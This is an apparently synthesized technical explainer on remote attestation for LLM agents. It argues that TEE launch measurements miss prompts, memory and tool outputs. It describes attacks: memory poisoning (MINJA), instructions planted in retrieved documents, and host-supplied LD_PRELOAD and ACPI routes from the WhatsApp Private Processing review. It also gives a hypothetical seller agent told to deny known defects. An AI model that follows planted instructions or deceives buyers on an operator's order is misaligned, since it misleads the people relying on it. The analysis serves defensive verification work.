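# The gap between an AI agent's attested launch code and its behavior at run time

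## What a launch measurement records

Remote attestation checks from a distance which program a computer has loaded. The hardware takes a cryptographic hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. It then signs a statement containing the hash with a key that the program's operator cannot extract. Cloud customers use attestation to decide whether to send private data to a rented machine. Developers have since applied it to language-model agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or making a payment. An agent's behavior is harder to verify this way than that of most software, because much of what determines it is text that arrives after the hardware has taken the hash.

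The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. This protection holds only within the hardware's threat model. Under AMD's threat model, described in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a hostile cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), misconfigure the platform, or start the customer's virtual machine from an altered image. The design relies on the provider only for availability, since the provider can always decline to run the virtual machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TEE's contents can still leak through physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing and similar traces.

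Intel SGX protects a single process, and *SNPGuard* (2024) attributes its slow adoption to the need to rewrite software for it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which suits agents because they rely on many ordinary libraries. AWS Nitro Enclaves also isolate a virtual machine, but the Nitro hypervisor takes the measurements and issues the signed statement, so the verifier has to trust the company that runs the host. Christer and Rezabek (2024) compare the Intel and AMD designs and find that they share an underlying concept but differ in their measurements, guarantees and message flows.

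### A buyer, a seller and a quote

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy 500 industrial pumps from a seller that also uses an agent. To get a useful offer, the buyer's agent has to disclose a confidential specification and a deadline, which the seller's sales staff could use to push up the price. The seller promises that its agent will keep the specification from the staff, offer only current list prices, and commit only stock that the warehouse holds. To support this promise, the seller's agent presents a valid quote, which is a hardware-signed statement containing the measurement of its program. The buyer's agent must decide whether to go ahead.

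The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a vocabulary for such encounters. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define these roles:

- The Attester produces evidence about itself. In the example this is the seller's machine.
- The Verifier appraises that evidence against a policy.
- The Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to decide what to do. This is the buyer's agent.
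- The Endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can produce genuine evidence.
- The Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements that the Verifier should expect.

The Verifier can be a separate service. In the RFC's passport model, the Attester obtains a result from the Verifier and shows it to any number of Relying Parties. In the background-check model, the Attester sends raw evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier. One machine can also be both Verifier and Relying Party, and the buyer's own software plays both roles in the pump purchase.

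The buyer's side should check signatures in ordinary code and pass the result to the model. A language model computes the same function inside a TEE and outside one, so it cannot detect where it or its counterpart is running. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) concludes from this that any evidence about the environment has to reach an agent as text in its context.

The split between Verifier and Relying Party also separates appraising a platform from checking whether an action is authorized. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives the example of a person who authorizes an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount. The Verifier appraises the platform, and the Relying Party separately checks that the authorization is valid and covers the supplier and the amount, so the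 payment can fail the Relying Party's check even if the platform passes appraisal.

### One attestation, step by step

**Loading and hashing.** The seller's cloud provider starts the virtual machine. On AMD SEV-SNP the hypervisor hands over the initial memory one page at a time, and a dedicated security processor folds each page into a running hash. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

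$LD := \mathrm{Hash}(LD \,\|\, \text{page} \,\|\, \text{page metadata})$

where $LD$ is the launch digest and $\|$ joins two strings. Each step hashes the result of the step before, so altering, dropping or reordering a single page produces a different final value. That final value is the launch measurement. The seller can load any image it likes, but it cannot choose what the hash comes out as.

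Whoever designs the deployment decides how much software those pages contain. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* states that the launch measurement on Google's SEV-SNP machines covers the virtual firmware, the starting state of each virtual processor, and the structure (without the contents) of a few special pages, but not the operating system. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that Contrast, a system for running containers in confidential virtual machines, uses the same AMD field for a digest of the kernel, the initial file system, and the kernel's command line. A buyer can therefore learn rather little from a matching launch measurement without knowing what was in the pages.

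**Filling the report data.** Once running, the seller's program requests a quote and passes along some bytes of its own, called the report data. On SEV-SNP the report data is 64 bytes long, and the firmware copies it into the signed statement without interpreting it. Programs usually put a hash there because a document would not fit. Contrast uses a digest of a random value that the other party supplied and the public key that the virtual machine uses for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Including the key creates a transport binding, which lets the buyer confirm that its connection ends inside the attested TEE and not at another machine replaying the TEE's quote. For Nitro, AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* specifies optional fields for a key, a nonce and free-form data, each up to 1,024 bytes.

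The meaning of the report data depends entirely on the program that wrote it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a public program $f$ that takes a public input $x$ and a secret input $s$ and returns $r = f(x, s)$. The program then places $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$ in the report data. A verifier can take $d$ as a truthful record of input and output only because $f$ is public, the measurement identifies $f$, and the code of $f$ computes $d$ in that way. If the seller's program hashed a made-up answer instead, the hardware would still sign it.

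**Signing.** On AMD, the security processor derives a signing key from a secret unique to the chip together with the version numbers of its firmware, and a chain of certificates links that key to AMD's root. On Intel, hardware instructions produce a report on the virtual machine; a small SGX program on the same host, the Quoting Enclave, then confirms that the report originated on that host and signs it, according to Intel. AMD calls the signed result an attestation report, AWS calls it an attestation document, and Intel calls it a quote, which is the term used here for all of them.

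**Verifying.** Intel describes four checks that a verifier can make, and the buyer's software needs every one:

1. The signature chains up to the manufacturer's root certificate, so the quote came from genuine hardware.
2. The platform's own firmware and security components are at an acceptable version.
3. The measurements equal the expected ones.
4. The report data holds the expected key or nonce.

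Jin and colleagues tested two of these by simulating a cheating developer. They changed a line of the measured code in 10 trials, and the measurement failed to match every time. In another 100 trials, they altered a random byte of the signed document, and the signature check always failed.

The third check needs a reference value, which is the measurement the verifier expects to see. For Nitro, the build tool prints three hashes when a developer builds an image: one for the image file, one for the kernel and startup code, and one for the application (AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives a worked example). If the seller publishes its source and the build is reproducible, the buyer can run the build and get the hashes independently. If the seller only announces a hash, a match shows that the seller is running the code with that hash, but not what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*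 (2026) likewise points out that attestation alone cannot convince a verifier that a proprietary agent's hidden code has any particular property. Even when the code is open source, somebody still has to read it, because the measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is any good. A Nitro verifier should also reject registers made up entirely of zeros, which an enclave reports when it is started in debug mode.

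The nonce in the fourth check is a random value that the verifier has just supplied. Nobody could have known it earlier, so a quote containing it cannot be an old recording. This property is called freshness. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows when the quote was signed, but not how old the signed values are. A quote that the hardware signed one second ago may carry a launch measurement taken months earlier, when the machine started.

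### Registers that change after launch

Some platforms also provide runtime registers, which software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. Extending a register replaces its content with the hash of the old content joined with a new entry. Only a restart can remove an entry, and a verifier who has the list of entries can recompute the final value and compare it with the register's.

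Intel TDX has one launch register, MRTD, and four runtime registers, called RTMRs. On Google Cloud, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware. RTMR[0] covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR[1] the boot loader, and RTMR[2] the kernel and its command line, while RTMR[3] is free for applications to use. A buyer who compares only MRTD has therefore checked only the firmware. SEV-SNP has a single launch register and no hardware counterpart to the RTMRs. Google's machines add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. It has its own extendable registers, but software, not the AMD processor, attests to their contents.

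The fields differ mostly in who gets to decide what goes into them:

| Field | Who determines the value | When | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The platform computes it from the image that the host loads | During launch | None |
| Host data (SEV-SNP) | The hypervisor supplies it | At the end of launch | None |
| Runtime register | Software inside the TEE extends it | During boot and afterwards | Additions only |
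| Report data | The running program fills it | At each request for a quote | A new value in every quote |

The runtime register and the report data are reliable only if software inside the TEE uses them correctly. For example, a program that never extends RTMR[3] leaves no record there of what it loaded. So before trusting either field, a verifier must identify the software responsible for it, starting with the launch measurement.

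### The parts of an agent

The contents of the seller's image depend on how the agent is built. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, a model and a harness. The model is a set of numerical weights that turns text into more text. The harness is the rest of the agent, a program that selects the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, stores state and checks results. The weights stay fixed during use (*Inference after coding agents*, 2026), so the harness must supply anything the agent seems to remember from an earlier conversation.

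When the buyer asks the seller's agent for 500 pumps, the harness assembles a context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions ("offer list prices only"), and adds tool definitions, which describe the actions the model can take, such as looking up stock or sending an offer. It may also add product sheets retrieved from a document store and notes on earlier dealings with this buyer. The model then requests a stock lookup. The harness runs the lookup, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call.

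Few of these pieces exist when the hardware takes its hash, and even the system prompt may not exist yet. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, a prompt builder composes the system prompt at initialization from separate modules, one of which is memory from previous sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) models memory more generally, as a store that both the host program and the agent can write to, with a retrieval step that inserts selected entries into the next prompt.

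| Part | In the seller's agent | Does it exist at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The program that runs the loop | Usually, though some designs load part of it later |
| Model weights | The model that writes the offers | Yes, but often on another company's servers |
| System prompt | "Offer list prices only" | Sometimes as a template; the final text often comes later |
| Tool definitions | Stock lookup, price lookup, send offer | Often, if they ship with the harness |
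| Retrieved data | Product sheets, current price list | Rarely |
| Tool outputs | "620 pumps in stock" | No |
| Memory | Notes on earlier dealings with this buyer | Not for anything learned since launch |

A launch measurement also misses any part that exists at launch but is outside the measured image. Model weights are the clearest example. A TEE suits an agent that runs an open model locally, but a model called through a provider's API runs outside that TEE. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers it generally infeasible to get large providers to change their serving systems. In Jin and colleagues' system, the measured program ran in a Nitro enclave and sent all its model calls to outside services.

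Owners also keep parts out of the image deliberately. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, built an agent system on a prototype of Arm's confidential virtual machines, with the agent, the model and the third-party applications each in a separate machine. Each machine starts from a publicly available image, connects to its owner and presents its signed measurement. The owner verifies the measurement before sending the proprietary part, which may be the model, the prompt or the agent's own code. Jin and colleagues follow a similar order, measuring a public wrapper that contains a guardrail (code or a model that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls against rules) and loading the developer's private agent afterwards. This order lets an outsider recompute the hash of the public image without seeing the private part. But the launch measurement then omits the prompt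 and the agent logic, which the seller has the most reason to hide and the buyer would most like to know about.

A valid, fresh quote shows the buyer that a genuine TEE loaded a program matching the reference value, and that this program put the buyer's nonce and the connection's key in the report data. It does not show which model, prompt, data and memory the program is now using, so the buyer cannot tell from the quote whether the seller's agent will keep any promise that the measured code does not enforce.

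## Why the same measured code can behave differently

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* writes the guarantee of a trusted computer as Output = Program(Input), meaning that the output came from running this program on this input. A launch measurement identifies the program. If the verifier knows only part of the input, many outputs are still possible, and the verifier can rely only on what they all have in common.

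### Properties that hold for every input

Write $f$ for the measured code and $u$ for the unmeasured input, which is everything that can affect the agent's behavior but that the verifier's evidence does not cover. For the pump seller's agent, $u$ may include the system prompt, the price list, the tool outputs and the notes in memory. It also includes the private agent that Jin and colleagues call $s$. Let $U$ be the set of all values of $u$ that are consistent with the evidence, and let $P$ be a property of the resulting behavior, such as "the agent offers list prices only". A verifier who knows only $f$ may conclude $P$ only if

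$$\forall u \in U:\ P(f(u))$$

A property that meets this condition is an invariant of $f$ over $U$. If even one $u$ in $U$ makes the agent break $P$, the verifier can't rule that case out, because the quote would look the same.

The verifier can conclude more if it has more evidence or if the developer improves $f$. If the seller publishes the system prompt and the quote covers its hash, $U$ shrinks to the inputs that contain that prompt. Every property that held for the larger set still holds, and others may too. Alternatively, the developer can add code that compares each offer with the price list and blocks any mismatch. The new program then has "a listed price or no offer" as an invariant, even though $U$ is as large as before.

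Language models usually draw each word from a probability distribution, so the same weights can produce different outputs on the same input, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out. The random draw can count as one more component of $u$. Even a verifier who knew every prompt and document would still face several possible behaviors, and might have to settle for a claim such as "$P$ holds in 99.9% of draws".

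$P$ should hold for every $u$ in $U$, even though most of these values are strange and engineers routinely rely on likely inputs, because the seller picks much of $u$ and may profit from exactly the values that break $P$. A buyer with a good contract, or years of honest dealings with this seller, can reasonably expect a decent system prompt, but that expectation rests on the contract and the history, not on the quote.

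### Two sellers with one measurement

Suppose two sellers offer the same pump and run the same open-source agent. The published image contains the harness and the weights of an open model, and it loads a system prompt after launch. Both sellers' document stores hold a bulletin warning that the pump's shaft seal fails above 80 °C. In the system prompt, the honest seller instructs the agent to answer truthfully and mention known defects. The dishonest seller instructs it never to mention defects and to reply that there are none on record if a buyer asks.

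The buyer's agent asks both sellers' agents about known faults. The honest seller's agent describes the seal problem, and the dishonest seller's agent says there are no defects on record. Both attestation quotes pass every check, and the measurements are identical because both agents run the same code. If the harness also hashes each answer into the report data, the buyer gets equally valid proof that the measured program produced each answer, including the false one.

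Both sellers have the same $f$, and both prompts belong to $U$. "The agent discloses known defects" holds for one seller and fails for the other, so it isn't an invariant, and the buyer cannot conclude it about either. This also hurts the honest seller, who has paid for trusted hardware but can't use the attestation quote to distinguish itself from a dishonest one.

Moving promises out of the prompt and into the measured code would help, although each check still relies on some input from outside:

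| Promise | Check in the measured code | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| List prices only | Block any offer whose price differs from the loaded price list | Whether the loaded list is current |
| Only stock on hand | Block any offer larger than the latest stock lookup | Whether the warehouse system returned the true count |
| Disclose known defects | Attach every stored bulletin on the product to the offer | Whether the store holds every bulletin |

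The seller's remaining promise, to keep the buyer's specification from the sales staff, is harder to enforce with a check in code. The program would have to close every channel through which text can leave the TEE, including the wording of a stock query.

### Scripts and prompts

The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it runs a payroll script or ransomware, so a verifier learns very little from measuring the interpreter alone. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit in workload identities, the short-lived credentials that cloud systems issue to running processes. These credentials authenticate "the container and not the content".

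Engineers have good remedies for scripts. A script is usually a file that the interpreter loads at a known moment, so the system can hash it first. Because the language has a grammar and a defined meaning, a reviewer or an analysis tool can work out what the script may do. The interpreter can also refuse whole classes of scripts, such as those that open a network connection. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) relied on this structure in Java programs, whose compiled form still carries type information, method signatures and the class hierarchy.

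A prompt has no such structure to analyze. A seller can write "never mention defects" in many ways and in any language, or only hint at it ("keep the conversation on the product's documented strengths"), so a filter for forbidden phrases will miss most versions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to list, and no grammar separates the acceptable ones from the rest.

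Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. If a product sheet contains the sentence "give everyone 20% off", a model may well follow it, whereas a Python program that reads the sheet would not normally execute its text. Retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory and the buyer's own messages can all act as instructions, so $U$ remains very large even when the system prompt is fixed.

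Even when the prompt is known, an agent's behavior is harder to predict than a script's, because the usual way to find out what a model will do with a prompt is to run it. Jin and colleagues recommend that developers limit the privately loaded agent to prompts and other non-executable material, so that it cannot run commands inside the TEE and bypass the measured code. This protects the harness's invariants, but the permitted text still influences what the model does.

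### Cases in which context changed the behavior

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced, somebody made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an xAI employee. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts and that xAI reversed it.

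xAI did not publish the technical details, so outsiders have only the company's word that nothing else changed. If the account is right, one edit to a piece of text altered the bot's answers across a large public platform, with no new model. Imagine that Grok had been running in a TEE whose measurement covered the harness and the weights but not the prompt. Its launch measurement would have been the same on May 13 and May 14.

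xAI responded by promising round-the-clock monitoring and stricter review, and by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets people read a prompt, but it doesn't show them that the running bot uses it.

Grok malfunctioned again in July, posting Nazi references. xAI traced the problem to an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). NDTV reported that the update was live for 16 hours and exposed Grok to extremist posts by X users, which it then mirrored. xAI said that the language model was not the cause. In this case the harmful instructions were embedded in code, so a launch measurement covering that code would have changed with the update. A verifier would have seen that the code had changed, but not how the change would affect the bot's replies,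 and the users' posts would have remained unmeasured.

People other than the operator can also change an agent's context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers, including one on MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory. The attacker only sends queries, and the injection succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often a planted record changes the agent's actions, but another paper in the survey found that injected memories can redirect what an agent does in later tasks. Evidence on slow attacks is thin, since Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks building up over several sessions. For the pump buyer, MINJA means that even an honest seller with an honest prompt cannot fully vouch for $u$, because an earlier customer may have planted a record in the agent's memory.

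### Attesting properties instead of hashes

A buyer who cares about behavior might want it attested directly. In 2004, researchers proposed two ways to do this.

Haldar and colleagues argued that hashes require the verifier to trust the vendor about how a program behaves, and that they work poorly with updates. Users can apply any subset of the available patches in any order, so the number of legitimate binaries grows exponentially. Their alternative, semantic attestation, uses a trusted Java virtual machine (a program that runs other programs). The verifier sends checking code to the virtual machine, which runs it against the application and attests to the result.

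The researchers built two prototypes. In a file-sharing network modeled on Gnutella, a "protocol watcher" inspected every message that a client sent. It checked that a client announcing itself gave its own network address, and that any file it offered existed on its machine. A test with 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher. The other prototype supported a volunteer project searching for large prime numbers. Before assigning work, the server had each client's virtual machine run speed and arithmetic tests. The researchers had no trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates began at the operating system.

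In this notation, the virtual machine and the watcher are $f$, and the application is part of $u$. The watcher creates an invariant because it checks every message, whichever application wrote it. Semantic attestation still depends on an ordinary hash one layer down, because the verifier needs it to trust the virtual machine and its libraries.

An agent developer can use this approach wherever a short program can check the property. For example, a watcher can easily confirm that an offered price is on the list. To catch the dishonest seller's lie, though, it would need the defect bulletins and a reliable way to recognize every possible denial of a defect. Recognizing those denials would take another language model or something similar, which can also make mistakes.

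In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried instead that hash-based attestation would let powerful vendors shut out alternatives such as Linux, and that users would lose access to data locked to one configuration whenever they installed a patch. They proposed that a trusted third party evaluate a configuration $S_0$ and sign a certificate stating that $S_0$ provides property $P$. In one version, the computer's security chip checks that the certificate names both the running configuration and the requested property, then signs $P$ together with the challenger's nonce. The challenger learns that the platform has $P$ without learning which software it runs.

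This proves that the platform started in configuration $S_0$ and that the third party vouched for $S_0$. Confidence that $S_0$ has the property depends on the quality of the evaluation. Sadeghi and Stüble observe that a platform's properties also depend on the security policy it enforces locally, and in an agent the system prompt often serves as that policy. Since the two pump sellers run the same image, a certificate for the image would apply to both. An evaluator who certified that it "discloses known defects" would be wrong about one seller, so an evaluator can safely certify only the image's invariants.

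Sadeghi and Stüble would have preferred a component that derived the properties automatically, but they judged this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. One reason for the difficulty is Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given nontrivial property of its input-output behavior.

The theorem does not prevent a developer from writing a particular program so that a proof of $P$ is feasible. Sadeghi and Stüble mention proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient can check. Code can also test each output as it appears. The price check works this way. It tests only the current offer, so it doesn't require predicting what the model will write.

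The language model itself, with fixed weights and a limited context, is a finite function. In principle somebody could check every input, so undecidability is probably the wrong thing to worry about. In practice there are too many inputs to check, at least $10^{500}$. It is also unclear what to check for, since nobody has a formal definition of "honest about defects". Sadeghi and Stüble noted the same difficulty, that even content providers could not formally specify the properties they wanted.

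### Attesting a test result

A more modest option is to test the model and attest the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, the code and the data to the result $R$. The signed statement goes into a public log. When a user later connects to the model, another TEE loads the weights and aborts if their hash differs from the logged one. The user can receive an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the response and $R$.

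One test of this used AWS Nitro Enclaves and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The model answered 51.4% correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases on ToxicChat. Because the enclave had no GPU, 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80, compared with \$0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in two runs outside the enclave, a difference that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. The uncompressed model, which also ran with a different context size, scored 58.9%. Their protocol lets a provider audit the compressed model, deploy the full one, and present the audit as a valid approximation. Based on these scores, the approximation can be off by several percentage points.

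Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, cover more operations and include the GPU in the attestation. For an evaluation, the signed evidence contains hashes of the model $\mathcal{M}$, the tokenizer $\mathcal{M}_{tok}$ (which converts text into tokens), the test data $\mathcal{D}_{te}$ and the score. It asserts that

$$\text{metric} \leftarrow \mathrm{Eval}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{M}_{tok}, \mathcal{D}_{te})$$

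A similar statement applies to a single response, $r = \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{M}_{tok}(q))$, where $q$ is the query. For a chat session, the evidence also covers a hash of the conversation history.

On Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, attesting an MMLU evaluation added 0.9% to 2.5% to the running time when the test data fit in protected memory, and up to 11.2% when the data stayed on disk. Attesting a session of 50 prompts added 4% to 11%. For a single inference the overhead was 46% to 66%, because the TEE has to hash the entire model no matter how little work follows. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols, to verify their protocol. That verification covers whether an attacker can forge or replay the evidence, not how well the model behaves.

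Both systems give strong evidence that a particular test produced a particular score. To establish an invariant, the buyer would have to generalize from the tested inputs $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to all of $U$. If a model passes 500 tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the inputs it will meet, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.6% of such inputs. But this bound doesn't apply to a dishonest seller, who will search for a system prompt that hides a defect instead of drawing one at random, and who needs to find only one.

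An audit of the pump agents' model would therefore give the same result for both sellers. Both agents use the same weights, so the logged hash matches and the score $R$ is genuine for each. The buyer still cannot tell which agent was instructed to hide the faulty seal unless the auditor ran the tests with each seller's own system prompt and the evidence ties that prompt to the agent now answering.

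## Finding inputs that the launch measurement misses

A system prompt is easy to recognize as an unmeasured input because someone wrote it deliberately. The pump seller's virtual machine also reads many things that its developers may never have thought of as input, such as settings files, a clock, and tables that describe the hardware. The host supplies most of these and can use a few of them to take complete control of the program inside the TEE. They all belong to $u$, so whoever builds or reviews an attested agent has to find them before claiming any invariant.

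Two security reviews of Private Processing show how to find inputs that the launch measurement misses. Private Processing is a service in which Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, runs language models inside TEEs to summarize users' messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, and Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment*. Unlike the seller's agent, Private Processing takes no actions, but the agent would read much the same inputs while starting up.

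### Auditing a measured image

The audit covers everything that the machine reads from power-on to its first request.

1. Write down what the launch measurement covers. On Meta's machines, Bakos Lang and colleagues found that AMD's hardware verified the firmware, the boot loader, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. The kernel then protected the main file system with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a known hash.
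2. List everything the host supplies, including disks, firmware tables, devices, network interfaces and the time. It's better to inspect a running machine than to rely on design documents. Hess and colleagues printed the files that the hypervisor offered through its firmware interface and found 17, plus one they had planted. The build scripts named 12 more entries to copy from a disk that the host attached.
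3. List everything that arrives from the operator or the network before the first request, such as weights, prompts, certificates and price lists.
4. Classify each item. It is *measured* if changing it changes a value that the verifier compares with a reference value. It is *validated* if measured code checks it and refuses to continue when the check fails. Everything else is *untrusted*.
5. Change each item and start the machine. If the measurement stays the same and the machine accepts the change, the item is untrusted, whatever the design documents say.

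The last step is a negative test, which checks what happens when something is wrong. Meta's design included a check that the model weights and prompts matched hashes in a public log. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the checking service printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. The configuration ordered the check to run before the main service, but the build tool had ignored the line that required the check to succeed. After Meta added the missing dependency, the machine did not start when the test was repeated.

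For the second step, Hess and colleagues recommend smatch, a tool that scans the kernel's source code for places where a driver reads a value the host can set. It flagged a driver for a hardware switch the virtual machine had no apparent reason to use. Removing such a driver is better than validating its input, because removal takes the input off the list.

Measuring an item fixes its value in $U$, while validating it only rules out values that fail the check. The audit should therefore record what each check establishes. For example, checking that a price list is well-formed does not establish that its prices are current.

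It also matters whether an item can act as code. Meta initially stored model weights, which look like plain numbers, in Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary commands when a program loads the file. Meta later moved to software that doesn't accept pickle files.

### The Trail of Bits review

Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had full access to Meta's source code and test machines. Their threat model included Meta employees with physical access to the servers, because Meta promises that even its own staff cannot read the messages.

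Trail of Bits reported 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all low severity or informational. In April 2026, the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* set out lessons for other developers. Its main rule is that a TEE must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

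#### Two inputs from the host

The disk that the host attached held a file of environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program at startup. The machine read this file after the launch measurement, and nothing validated it. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a specified library into the program before any other.

An insider could therefore set LD_PRELOAD to a malicious library. They could get the library onto the machine by giving it a name ending in ".json", because the copying script accepted any file with such a name in a certain folder. The malicious code would then run with full privileges and could copy out every message. Clients would still accept the quote, because the launch measurement covered neither file.

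Meta now allows only a fixed set of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This keeps an attacker from loading code, but a value can still be wrong. If the pump seller used the same rules, the address of a fake warehouse server would pass.

The hardware description tables, known as ACPI tables, were a less obvious route. An operating system reads them at startup to learn which devices it has, and they can contain small programs that it runs. The hypervisor supplies them separately from the memory pages that AMD's processor hashes. Hess and colleagues wrote a table describing a fake device whose startup routine wrote a marker value to a chosen memory address. When they started the machine with this table, the marker appeared at that address. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or keys.

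Meta fixed this with a new boot loader that contains a hash of the expected table and checks the supplied table against it. If the host changes only the table, the check fails. If the host also changes the expected hash, the launch measurement changes and clients refuse to connect. A boot loader can check any file known in advance the same way, including an agent's weights or a fixed prompt.

#### Two missing checks in the client

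Even a complete image can give poor protection if the verifier skips a check. AMD regularly patches its security processor's firmware, and each quote lists the firmware's version numbers. The WhatsApp app checked that these numbers met a minimum, but the firmware itself supplies them. An attacker who had taken over an old, vulnerable version could therefore report the latest version numbers, along with any launch measurement.

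AMD's certificates are a more reliable source for the firmware version. The signing key depends on that version, so old firmware cannot derive the key for a newer one. AMD's certificate for each key states the key's firmware version. The app now checks that the versions in the certificate and the quote match, and it enforces a minimum version written into its source code.

This protection is limited on older chips. Researchers have extracted the keys for any firmware version from AMD's Zen 3 processors using voltage glitches, which briefly disturb the power supply. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend accepting only Zen 4 or later, for which they knew of no such published attack.

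The app also lacked a freshness check. The server's quote contained a hash of its TLS key but no random value from the client, so the same quote worked for any number of sessions. An attacker who extracted the key once could impersonate the service from then on from an ordinary computer.

In one scenario, a dishonest engineer buys an AMD processor, starts the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and attacks its memory in private until he or she extracts the key. The engineer then installs a server on Meta's network that presents the stolen key and quote to users. The app would have accepted the server because it did not check which chip had signed the quote.

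Meta now includes a random value from the client's TLS handshake in every quote, and the client checks that it matches. This check shows that the quote is fresh, but it doesn't stop relay attacks, in which the attacker passes on a live quote from a genuine TEE. Meta only partly resolved the question of which chips to accept. It publishes a hash of each approved chip's certificate, but outsiders cannot confirm that those chips are in Meta's buildings or that nobody has tampered with them.

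#### A hash that left out the file names

One low-severity finding would matter more for an agent than it did for WhatsApp. Meta hashed a folder of private files, such as prompts, by hashing each file's contents and then hashing the results in order of file name:

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Hash}(c_1) \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(c_2))$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contents. The file names are not in $d$, so renaming the files without changing their order leaves the hash the same. Meta's service had one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Hess and colleagues show that an insider could rename the files so that the program used the short prompt for long conversations and ignored the other.

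Meta left this open, replying that the private files contain no code and that it had taken steps to ensure this. That reply is reasonable if the worry is stolen messages, but a file without code can still change what an agent does. For example, the pump seller's folder might hold a prompt named "customers", telling the agent to disclose defects, and an unused one named "test", telling it to deny them. The seller could rename the first to "archive" and the second to "customers". The contents would stay in the same order, so $d$ would not change, but the agent would now deny defects. Packing the folder into a single archive file and hashing that file, as the reviewers recommend, would cover the names too.

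### Images that outsiders cannot rebuild

When Meta announced the service in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), it promised that independent researchers would be able to continuously verify the service's privacy and security. To verify it fully, they would have to rebuild the image from its source code, but Hess and colleagues found that nobody outside Meta could do so. They rated this a high-severity problem.

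At the time, a developer compiled the boot loader by hand, and the system fetched it from internal storage when deploying a machine. The image also mixed public software packages with Meta's own compiled programs. Changing a single instruction in one of these programs could create a backdoor that would be very hard to find without the source code.

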